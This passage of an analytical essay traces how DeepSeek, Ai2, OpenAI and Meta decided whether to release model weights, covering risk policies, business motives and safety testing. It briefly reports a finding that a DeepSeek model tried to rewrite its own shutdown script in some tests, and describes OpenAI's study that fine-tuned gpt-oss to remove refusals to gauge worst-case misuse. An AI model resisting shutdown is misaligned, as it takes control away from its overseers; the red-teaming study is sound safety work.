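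The V4 releases are weaker evidence, because by 2026 DeepSeek had strong open competitors. Brand and Lambert reported in October that a model from the phone maker Xiaomi ranked highest among open models on one widely used index. If DeepSeek had closed V4, many customers could have switched to Xiaomi or another Chinese developer. This situation resembles that of the company in the last row of the invented example, which has a large paid business and good free rivals.

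DeepSeek's strongest claim to have acted against its own interest is its release on 20 October 2026 of DeepInfer, the efficient in-house software with which it ran its models. V4-Pro fills 865 gigabytes, so most customers rent access to it from DeepSeek or another company that hosts it. DeepInfer had been DeepSeek's advantage over those hosts, and estimates that Brand and Lambert cite put DeepSeek's gross margin at up to 90%. Brand and Lambert said this was the first time a leading lab had shared such tools. They expected other hosts to adopt the software quickly, which would lower prices for DeepSeek's models or raise the hosts' own margins.

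Gao Xi, a DeepSeek engineer, said the company aimed to hasten artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. In Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster*, he said the opponent was "not other model developers but the passing time". DeepSeek may also have had commercial reasons. If hosts can run its models cheaply, more people will use them, including customers whom DeepSeek lacks the chips to serve, and outside programmers may improve the software. Still, DeepSeek gave competitors part of the advantage that made its paid service profitable while it was preparing to answer to shareholders. It is therefore reasonable to think Liang values openness for its own sake, although nobody outside the company can say how much income he gave up.

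### The conditions of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page risk policy that, for the first time, set out when it would not release weights. The policy restated DeepSeek's commitment to open weights but required separate approval for downloads and for online services, so the company could offer a model through its API while withholding the weights. The policy covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. DeepSeek grades a model separately in each area by comparing it with other developers' models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

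| Level | Capability in a risk area | Condition for releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the leading closed ones | Analysis against "red lines", measures to reduce risk, approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

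DeepSeek must also test every release candidate without the filters that protect its online service, because the download does not include them. The filters can make a large difference. About a week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

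These exceptions are far more specific than Zuckerberg's in 2024, which had no test or threshold. But the grading relies on expert judgement rather than fixed scores, and DeepSeek did not commit to publishing the full analysis of its safety margins. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) wrote that the ethics committee includes managers and product staff as well as safety and legal staff, and doubted whether such self-imposed rules would hold when they conflicted with commercial interests.

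The way the levels are defined makes that conflict likely. A model reaches L3 when it matches the best closed models in a dangerous capability, and such a model will often be good enough to sell at a high price. DeepSeek would then have its strongest safety and commercial reasons for withholding the weights at the same time, and outsiders would learn much about its convictions only if it released the model.

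It is unclear whether the policy is in force. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) notes that DeepSeek had taken the document off its website by 4 December, but ChinaTechNews still described it as the company's policy a day later.

### Ai2 and the OLMo models

Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, has released more than DeepSeek with each model. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded the institute in Seattle in 2014. With its first OLMo language model, in February 2024, it published the weights, the training data, the code and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Researchers can therefore trace something a model has learned back to the training text it came from. DeepSeek describes itself as "adhering to an open-source approach", but it does not publish its training data.

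Allen's fortune paid for the institute's early work. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to Ai2's development of open models for science. Nvidia's contribution fits its wider strategy, since researchers who build on OLMo need chips. These funders are paying Ai2 for openness. A closed model could cost the institute its grants and would bring in little revenue unless Ai2 also built a sales business. In the release rule, *r* is small and *a* includes this funding, so Ai2 would publish its models even if its managers did not care about openness. They probably do care, since they chose to work at such an institute, but their releases cannot prove it.

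Ai2 also has less to sell than the leading commercial developers. The largest Olmo 3 model, released in November 2025, has 32 billion parameters. In October 2026 Brand and Lambert called Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from the start-up Reflection, the strongest American open model under a permissive licence. Olmo is more valuable for what researchers can learn from how Ai2 made it than as a commercial product.

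Each time Ai2 publishes a new collection of training data, it takes a legal risk that DeepSeek avoids. Copyright holders can search the data for their own work and use what they find in a lawsuit, which gives commercial developers a reason to keep their training data private.

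## OpenAI's move to closed models and its return to open weights

OpenAI, like Ai2, began as a non-profit funded by donations. When its founders announced it on 11 December 2015, they wrote that they would strongly encourage their researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. By 2023 OpenAI was selling access to GPT-4 and would not reveal even the model's size. In August 2025 it released two open-weight language models, its first since 2019.

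### What the founders said in public and in private

OpenAI's founding statement made a weaker commitment to openness than many people remember. It "strongly encouraged" researchers to publish but did not require them to, and the founders did not promise to release any particular system. The impression of a stronger commitment came from their warm remarks about openness in interviews and from the organisation's name.

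OpenAI's founders privately had reservations about openness from the start. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages made public through Elon Musk's later lawsuit, includes a proposal Sam Altman sent Musk in June 2015, six months before the launch. Altman expected "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". In November he suggested bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

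Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, expressed the best-known reservation about openness in an email on 2 January 2016. He was replying to a message Musk had forwarded to colleagues, in which a correspondent warned that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Sutskever wrote that if AI improved very suddenly and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, published research would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. He therefore thought OpenAI should become "less open" as it got "closer to building AI". He took the "Open" in OpenAI's name to mean that everyone should share the benefits of AI once it was built, and thought OpenAI could keep the science to itself. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk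 agreed, replying "Yup".

OpenAI published this email in March 2024, after Musk sued it for becoming what his complaint called a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (quoted in Fortune, 2024). The main text of OpenAI's post, *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), ends the quotation just before the remark about recruitment. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* focused on that remark and concluded that openness had mostly been a recruiting tactic.

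Other messages in the archive give this some support. Three days before the launch, Musk wrote of the founding announcement, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." Greg Brockman, another founder, wanted wording that would appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire. Google's DeepMind was offering those researchers far more money, so a promise of open, public-spirited work was one of the few advantages OpenAI had. But Musk's email also included a draft opening paragraph about keeping AI from being "overly concentrated", and Altman's version made the same point. The founders may have believed in the principle and also seen that it helped with hiring, and these emails do not show how much each mattered.

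The founders did not keep the exception entirely to themselves. In March 2016 a fact-checker at Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted a reply, which Musk approved, saying that giving research away was best in the short term but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter saying it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in the future. From then on, anyone could see that its openness was conditional. But neither the email nor the charter contained a test for when the condition had been met, so OpenAI would judge for itself when it was "closer to building AI".

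### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI first used the exception in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The company released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

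Some researchers thought the warnings were exaggerated and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. But OpenAI sold no access to its models in 2019, so it had no commercial reason to hold the model back. It named a danger, waited to see whether the danger appeared, and then released the weights, which is roughly how a reserved exception should work.

OpenAI said in 2024 that it had realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year for computing. By its account, the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a court filing in which Musk's lawyers stated that Microsoft's board had first approved $2 billion and then halved the sum, hoping that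 this would "press OpenAI to commercialize". The lawyers had an interest in stressing commercial pressure, but a $1 billion investment would have created some in any case.

In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, through an API. It said it was withholding the weights because the income would pay for research, few outsiders could run so large a model, and an API would let it cut off customers who misused the system. Preventing misuse became a weaker reason to withhold the weights as similar models became available. In July 2022 an international group of researchers released BLOOM, an open model of about the same size, but OpenAI still did not publish GPT-3's weights.

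With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI stopped publishing the science as well. The GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as reasons. In 2016, Sutskever had justified future secrecy by the danger of powerful AI. He told The Verge in March 2023 that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected this to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly in its early years.

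OpenAI continued to publish some models, including CLIP, which matches images with text, in 2021 and the speech-recognition model Whisper in September 2022. It was not selling access to either model at the time of release.

### The open model that OpenAI planned in 2022

The lawsuit also revealed a plan for an open language model. Willison (2026) reproduces an email that Altman sent to the board on 1 October 2022, after what Altman called extensive discussions of open-source strategy. He wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on consumer hardware, before Stability AI, which made the image generator Stable Diffusion, or anyone else released one. He expected this to discourage rivals from releasing equally capable models and to make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

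His colleagues had similar views. In text messages from 2022 that Heath quotes, Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a sideshow and not doing enough "to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, another senior executive, saw a chance to set standards for a fast-growing group of developers and bring the technology to as many people as possible. She expected this would also help OpenAI keep its lead and reduce competition, but she objected to rushing out a model within weeks just because Stability was said to be preparing one.

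The idea was to release a model good enough to destroy a newcomer's market but too weak to damage OpenAI's own. If anyone could download a GPT-3-level model for free, a start-up could hardly charge for one, and investors would have little reason to back it. OpenAI already had a much better model, GPT-4, which it had shown to its board that summer. According to a draft book chapter filed in the case, Altman demonstrated it at Bill Gates's house in August. Under the release rule, help to rivals is one of the costs of openness (*k*). This release would have harmed rivals instead, so that part of the cost would have been negative.

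OpenAI never released the model. It launched ChatGPT two months after Altman's email and soon had a large paid business to protect. It was also negotiating a $10 billion investment from Microsoft, which, according to Musk's lawyers, wanted to see $100 million in revenue first. It is unclear whether either development stopped the plan. But the email shows that Altman favoured an open release more than two years before DeepSeek released R1, and that he defended it to his board as a way to hold competitors back.

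### Altman's answer of January 2025

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Altman took questions on Reddit. A user asked whether OpenAI would consider releasing some model weights and publishing more research. Altman said the company was discussing it and that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI shared this view and that it was not the company's highest priority at the time, but news reports often left this out.

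Those additions made the answer one executive's opinion in a divided company, with no plan attached. Altman didn't say which principle OpenAI had got wrong, though "wrong side of history" sounds like a judgment on one. Elsewhere in the session he praised R1 and predicted that OpenAI would keep a smaller lead than in earlier years. In Habibi's formal model, a firm turns towards openness as its lead over the best free alternative shrinks, without any change in its values.

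In February, Altman asked his followers on X whether they would prefer a small model at the level of o3-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper reasoning models, or the best model that could run on a phone. The o3-mini-level model won narrowly. On 31 March, he announced plans for an open-weight model with reasoning abilities. He wrote that OpenAI had long considered such a release but had put other priorities first, and that it would do extra safety work because outsiders would modify the model. He also mocked Meta's licence threshold, promising not to do anything "silly" like barring services with more than 700 million monthly users.

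OpenAI had enough money to give a model away. On the day of the announcement, it also disclosed a funding round of up to $40 billion that valued it at $300 billion, and by June its sales were running at about $10 billion a year.

The open-weight model missed its first two release dates. In June, Altman postponed it, citing what ActuIA reported as an unexpected and remarkable technical breakthrough that needed more time. On 12 July, the week of the new launch date, he postponed it again, this time for further safety tests, noting that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out.

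### What OpenAI released and what it kept

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and the smaller has 21 billion. Both use only a few of their many specialised sub-networks for each word or word fragment, so the larger model has about 5 billion parameters active at a time and the smaller has 3.6 billion. OpenAI also compressed the weights so that the larger model can run on one 80-gigabyte data-centre chip and the smaller on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

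The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the models and has no threshold, though OpenAI added a usage policy. VentureBeat considered the licence the release's biggest feature, particularly for businesses concerned about privacy, and noted that many Chinese developers already used it. OpenAI described the training data only in general terms, so the models do not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

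OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) put the larger model close to o4-mini, a paid reasoning model that it had launched in April, and the smaller one close to o3-mini. The larger model matched or beat o4-mini in competitive programming and the use of software tools, and did better in competition mathematics and on questions about health. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document that accompanied the weights, contains less flattering comparisons too:

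| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge in 14 languages, correct answers | 81.3% | 75.7% | 85.2% |
| Short factual questions without web access, correct answers | 16.8% | 6.7% | 23.4% |
| Questions about people without web access, wrong answers | 49.1% | 53.2% | 36.1% |
| Resisting a user's attempts to override the operator's instructions | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |

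OpenAI attributed the factual errors to the models' size, because smaller models store less knowledge. It did not know why the models were worse at following an operator's instructions. For a business running a public chatbot, that weakness could matter more than a good score in mathematics.

On release day, Fortune (2025) quoted Altman as calling the model "the result of billions of dollars of research". The last stage, training the larger model, took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. That would have cost only about $4.2 million at the rental price of $2 an hour that DeepSeek had assumed for V3. Most of the value came from techniques that OpenAI had developed for o3 and its other paid models. Competitors could study the finished model's behavior, but OpenAI did not publish the training methods in enough detail for them to repeat the work.

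OpenAI kept o3 closed, and o3 was stronger than either open model on most tests. Two days after releasing the open models, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which replaced both o3 and o4-mini in ChatGPT. The open models could read and write only text, and OpenAI said its API was still the best option for developers who wanted images, built-in tools or close integration with its platform. Naveen Rao had predicted a model of this kind, big but not too big. The timing also repeats a 2022 plan, in which Altman proposed giving away a GPT-3-level model while GPT-4 was still unreleased.

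### The study of worst-case misuse

Developers had usually assessed an open model by checking how often it refused dangerous requests. Refusal rates are a poor guide to how a model will behave after release, because users can retrain it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers therefore attacked their own model before releasing it. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

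OpenAI researchers first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero without making the model less capable. They then trained one version to be as strong as possible in biology, with access to the web. They trained another to be as strong as possible in cybersecurity, using exercises in which the model searches for hidden data on a deliberately vulnerable system.

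OpenAI measured the results against its Preparedness Framework, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level, so Wallace and colleagues mainly compared the results with o3's.

In biology, the retrained model scored a point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's internal tests and lower on the others. In tests run with the outside organisation SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3 on every test, and no model completed the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the High level in either field.

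The researchers also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would add to what people could already do with free models. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model in biology, but the margins were small, and on most tests some existing model scored close to the ordinary version. The researchers had not given the competing models the same hostile training, so they probably overstated the difference. They concluded that the added risk was small but cautioned that the measurements were noisy.

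That conclusion depended partly on timing. OpenAI first compared its model mainly with DeepSeek's R1. Partway through the work, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, and OpenAI found that these models were advanced enough that gpt-oss no longer moved the open frontier significantly. Kimi K2 came out in the same week as Altman's second postponement, and Qwen 3 Thinking about two weeks later. The delay therefore reduced the marginal risk of gpt-oss without any change to the model itself. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues warned developers to consider absolute risk as well.

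The study has other gaps, several of which it lists. The specialist training data was limited, the software around the model was simple, and most of the biology tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. The outside reviewers (SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang) made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent, and published the other three, which it declined.

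Even so, this check was far stricter than the one Zuckerberg had described for Llama. OpenAI had a named threshold and published evidence that its model was below it. Outsiders still had to trust OpenAI's interpretation of its own test results, as they later would with DeepSeek.

The threshold also suited OpenAI's business, and a company that cared only about income would have drawn the line in much the same place. OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, its most capable product at the time, as High in biology in July 2025, and GPT-5's reasoning model in August. Its framework requires strong safeguards for such models, and nobody knew how to build safeguards into open weights that a determined user could not remove. OpenAI could therefore cite safety both to keep its most valuable models closed and to justify releasing the less valuable one.

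### Why OpenAI changed course

Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that if OpenAI had not released open-weight models, the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models. He called this a factor in the decision and added, "Wasn't the only one, but that loomed large."

Altman's remark can be read as patriotic, commercial, or both. OpenAI gave a patriotic reason when it wrote that open models made in the United States would help expand "democratic AI rails". But it also made gpt-oss compatible with the API for its paid models, so a programmer who started with the free model could switch to a paid one with little effort, while one who started with DeepSeek or Qwen might never become an OpenAI customer.

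Customers did want open-weight models. Before the launch, OpenAI worked with the telecoms company Orange, the data company Snowflake and the research centre AI Sweden, in some cases to let them run the models on their own premises. Organisations like these had wanted to keep data in-house for years, but OpenAI had left that market to Llama and others. In 2025, customers could get a reasoning model about as good as o1 for free, so OpenAI had more to lose by continuing to ignore them.

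The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which encouraged developers to release open models, came too late to explain OpenAI's decision to return to open weights. It appeared on 23 July 2025, almost four months after Altman's announcement. By then the release was nearly ready, and the plan meant that the administration would welcome it. Altman may have expected the policy, but there is no need to assume that he did.

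OpenAI also faced pressure over its origins. The Star's *OpenAI releases free, downloadable models in competition catch-up* (2025) connected the release with calls for the company to share its technology in the spirit of the non-profit it had once been. Musk's lawsuit kept that history in the news. But OpenAI first responded to the suit in 2024 by publishing Sutskever's email and arguing that its mission never required openness, and it released no language model's weights for another 17 months. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 because Musk had sued too late, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

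Better safety testing made the release easier to defend. Wallace and colleagues relied on methods that OpenAI used to train its reasoning models. OpenAI did not have those methods in 2022, so it could not have run the same study then. Such a test can remove an objection to releasing a model, but it does not give a company a reason to release one. In the messages about the earlier plan that have become public, Altman and his colleagues discussed Stability, standards and funding, but not how they would test the model.

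Competition from free models best explains when OpenAI released gpt-oss. OpenAI sold far more access in 2025 than in 2022, so the revenue at stake (*r*) was much larger. But R1 and its successors had reduced the share of that revenue that depended on keeping an o4-mini-level model private (*p*), and GPT-5 was about to draw paying customers to more capable models. OpenAI probably gave up little by releasing gpt-oss, and it gained goodwill and a foothold among developers. This explanation does not fully account for the timing, because the same reasoning would have supported a release in 2024, when Llama 3.1 was already free and GPT-4o was the model to protect. Some of the delay may have been due to the disagreement inside the company that Altman mentioned on Reddit, or to other work.

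None of this proves that Altman was insincere about the wrong side of history. The release just wasn't expensive enough to test him.

### After gpt-oss

In October 2025, OpenAI followed gpt-oss with gpt-oss-safeguard, two versions of the same models retrained specifically to classify content according to a safety policy that the user writes. They were no larger than the originals.

OpenAI does not appear to have released a larger or newer general-purpose open model since then. In spring 2026, a user in the OpenAI community forum thread *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models* was still asking for a successor and proposed distilling one from GPT-5.5. In August 2026, OpenAI published speed tests of its own Jalapeño chip in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, using the year-old gpt-oss-120b as a test model. The releases OpenAI lists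 between July and early November 2026 include GPT-5.6, several versions of GPT-6 and a new image generator, none with open weights.

OpenAI did not break a promise by stopping after gpt-oss. In 2025 it had invited developers to build on gpt-oss and praised a "healthy open model ecosystem", but it did not say it would update the models. Developers who expected a series, as Llama developers once had from Meta, were basing that expectation on a single release.

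OpenAI's silence is harder to reconcile with Altman's stated worry about Chinese models, because those models became much stronger in 2026. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was almost at the frontier, and a model at the level of o4-mini no longer offered developers a serious American alternative. If OpenAI wanted to stop the world from building on Chinese weights, it had more reason to release a good model in 2026 than in 2025.

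OpenAI had a commercial reason not to release a competing open model. To win developers back from V4-Pro, it would have had to give away something close to the models it was selling. A weaker release would have cost it little but attracted few people. Safety concerns may also have discouraged a release. Wallace and colleagues had warned in 2025 that even small open models might soon reach the High level, and that developers would then need new ways to stop users from retraining them for harm. An open model good enough to compete with DeepSeek's in 2026 might well have failed the test that gpt-oss passed.

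OpenAI still supported openness in public. In July 2026, it signed an industry letter backing open-weight models the weekend after the letter launched, although most of its own models were closed, as Axios (2026) observed.

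## Meta's withdrawal from open release, 2025 to mid-2026

Six days before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Managers at Meta had already discussed a closed model. Over the next year, the company released no new generation of Llama. It built a different family of models under new leaders, kept the first one closed, and began charging outside developers to use it.

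### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with open weights, as it had the earlier generations. The most capable downloadable version, Maverick, had 400 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta developing open-source versions of upcoming AI models* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, describes Llama 4 as "widely panned as a dud". Meta later admitted that it had published test scores from specialised versions of the models that it never released, and that the released version did not do as well. A former Meta executive denied an accusation that the company had also trained the models on the test questions, according to Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*.

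Meta had also announced a larger model, Behemoth. It finished training Behemoth but delayed the release because of "poor internal performance", according to a New York Times report that Analytics India Magazine summarised. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, called Behemoth an "epic fail" and contrasted it with Llama 3's dominance among open models.

These failures weakened the commercial case for openness, because Meta gained from Llama only if others used it. In 2024 Zuckerberg had counted on researchers to improve the models and on chipmakers to tune their hardware for them. By spring 2025, developers could download DeepSeek's R1 under a more permissive licence, and Llama 4 gave them little reason to stay with Meta.

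### A new laboratory considers a closed model

Zuckerberg responded by changing Meta's AI leadership. In June 2025 Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a start-up that supplies training data, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang. On 30 June Zuckerberg placed the company's AI groups under a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and made Wang Meta's first chief AI officer. In a memo obtained by Fortune (2025), Zuckerberg promised "doing what it takes for Meta to lead the way". He and Wang then recruited researchers from competitors with pay packages, including shares, that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

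In early July, Wang and a few other senior members of the lab discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead, according to two people with knowledge of the matter who spoke to the New York Times. The report appeared in the Bangkok Post as *Meta’s superintelligence lab weighs a major strategy shift* (2025). The teams working on Behemoth had already stopped testing it. Notebookcheck later reported that Meta had dropped the model and its leaders had also looked into licensing systems from other companies. Licensing would have made Meta dependent on a competitor, which Zuckerberg said in 2024 he most wanted to avoid.

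Meta's leaders began discussing a closed model when their largest open one had turned out too weak and nobody had reported that it was dangerous. That timing matters for any explanation based on safety.

### The letter of 30 July 2025

Zuckerberg set out the purpose of Meta's new lab in a short public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. In three sentences near the end, he wrote that the benefits of superintelligence should be "shared with the world as broadly as possible", but that it would "raise novel safety concerns", and that Meta would need to be rigorous about reducing these risks and careful about what it chose to open source.

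In the first of these sentences, Zuckerberg promised to share the benefits of superintelligence, which a company can do without sharing the weights. Ilya Sutskever had interpreted the "Open" in OpenAI's name in much the same way in 2016. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg had gone further and argued that the models themselves should be widely distributed. In the 2025 letter, he stressed Meta's ability to deliver technology "to billions of people across our products".

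The safety warning concerned superintelligence, which Zuckerberg defined that day as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. Meta had no such system, so readers could take the letter to mean that the next few models would be unaffected, or that the company was preparing the public for a closed one. Zuckerberg's use of the word "choose" committed Meta to neither, and he named no capability that would rule out a release.

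Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* compared the letter with its 2024 predecessor, in which Zuckerberg had argued that open models would be safer than the alternatives. He had already reserved a safety exception in his 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, but that year he presented wide release mainly as a protection against misuse. In 2025 he mentioned wide release only as something that required care, and he did not explain the change.

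On Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), held the same day, a JPMorgan analyst asked whether Zuckerberg's thinking on open source had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and sought greater returns on its spending. Zuckerberg replied, "I don't think that our thinking has particularly changed on this." He said Meta had always released some models and kept others, and that he expected the company to remain a leader in open source.

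He then gave two practical reasons for holding models back. Some were becoming so big that few others could use them, and Meta would have to ask whether releasing those was useful or "primarily helping competitors". He said safety would raise "a whole different set" of concerns as Meta approached real superintelligence.

Zuckerberg's denial was fair as a description of Meta's rules, since he had told Patel in April 2024 that he had not committed to releasing everything. It was less accurate about his reasons, because he now raised a worry about competitors that he had dismissed in the 2024 letter.

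The objection about size was not new either. Meta had released the largest Llama 3.1 model even though it was far too big for an ordinary computer. Cloud companies can run very large models and rent them to everyone else, as they now do with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. But the organisations best able to study and retrain such a model are other large developers, so the objection about size is partly the same as the objection about competitors.

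Only the safety reason appeared in the public letter. It could still have been sincere, since the letter was about the distant future and the analyst had asked about returns. But in his answer, Zuckerberg moved straight from open source to what he called a "massive bet". Meta expected capital spending of $66 billion to $72 billion in 2025, and he wanted what it built to improve Meta's own products.

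On the same call, he said Meta was making good progress towards Llama 4.1 and 4.2. A year later, Meta's developer site still listed Llama 4 as the newest Llama.

### From Avocado to Muse Spark

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and one of the best-known advocates of open research, left the company on 20 November 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Meta Superintelligence Labs*. Wang and his colleagues had discussed a closed model four months earlier, so LeCun's departure cannot explain why Meta first considered one.

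In December, sources told Bloomberg that Meta planned to keep its future language models closed. SiliconANGLE reported that Meta was developing two proprietary systems, a language model code-named Avocado and a generator of images and other media code-named Mango.

Meta released Muse Spark, the new lab's first model, on 8 April 2026 without downloadable weights. It was Meta's first reasoning model and ran the Meta AI assistant. Meta offered API access only to selected partners, in a private preview. Kahn pointed out that this made Muse Spark even more proprietary than rivals' closed models, which any paying developer could use.

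Muse Spark put Meta back among the leading developers, though not in front. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, it scored 89.5%, against 92.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 92.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) acknowledged gaps in coding and long autonomous tasks, and said the company could now match Llama 4 Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the computing power.

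Meta described the new model, the first it withheld, as "small and fast by design", so Zuckerberg's July 2025 concern that some models were too big for other people to use did not apply. His concern about helping competitors still applied, because the weights would have revealed the model's design to them. They could also have trained their own systems on its outputs without paying Meta or accepting its terms.

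Two days before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported that the closure would be partial. According to its sources, Meta planned to offer versions of the new models under an open-source licence eventually, but first wanted to keep some parts proprietary and make sure that a release would not add new levels of safety risk. Wang had indicated that some of the largest models would stay closed. The sources said he wanted developers to have an American open model and thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were focused on governments and businesses while Meta served consumers. Axios interpreted the plan as a hedge, open enough to attract developers while protecting the models that gave Meta an edge.

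The sources were anonymous, but Zuckerberg confirmed their main point on launch day, writing on Threads that the Muse family would include "new open source models" (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026). Neither he nor the sources gave a date or said how capable the open versions would be, so Meta could meet that expectation with a model much weaker than its best. The first open release came in August, when Meta published Muse Glimmer, a series distilled from Muse Spark (Fortune, 2026).

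### Meta begins to sell access

On 8 July 2026 Meta opened the Meta Model API to developers in the United States as a public preview, with an updated model, Muse Spark 1.1. *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (De Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026) explained how to connect software written for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models by changing a few settings. Prices started at $1.25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) sent to the model and $4.25 per million it produced.

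Meta's output price was roughly a sixth to a twelfth of what competitors charged. *Meta Sparks A Price War* listed their prices as $25 for Claude Opus 4.8, $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 for Claude Fable 5. It also reported that Zuckerberg presented the low price as an attack on the other labs' economics. A cheap closed model can hurt competitors in some of the same ways as a free one, but Meta can raise its price later.

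In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg argued that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue "like it does for closed providers" (quoted in Nolan). That premise no longer held in July 2026, when the API made Meta a closed provider with sales that publishing the weights of Muse Spark 1.1 could undercut. The revenue at stake in the release rule (*r*) was no longer close to zero.

Meta's revenue from generative AI was probably still small. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said in July 2025 that she did not expect generative AI to contribute meaningfully to revenue that year or the next. Advertising brought in $46.6 billion of Meta's $47.5 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2025. Meta also chose to withhold Muse Spark's weights three months before it opened the API to the public, so it was not protecting an established business.

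By not releasing its model openly in April 2026, Meta kept the chance to build a business selling access to it. An open release would have ended that chance, which was worth more to Meta in 2026 than in 2024 because it now had a model that businesses might pay for.

### Whether Meta's own exceptions applied

Zuckerberg's 2024 safety exception included no test for when it applied, but by 2026 Meta had written rules. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced an earlier, differently titled version, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Meta rates a model "high" risk if deploying it could substantially contribute to one of several scenarios leading to catastrophe, such as a small group with little skill learning to carry out complex chemical or biological work. Meta may deploy a high-risk model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to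 "moderate or lower". The same rules apply to open, API and closed releases, according to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, placed Muse Spark at the high risk level because Meta could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model would contribute materially to the company's chemical and biological scenarios. The report rated the model moderate or lower in the other two areas. When Meta tested Muse Spark 1.1 in July, it could not rule out high risk in cybersecurity either.

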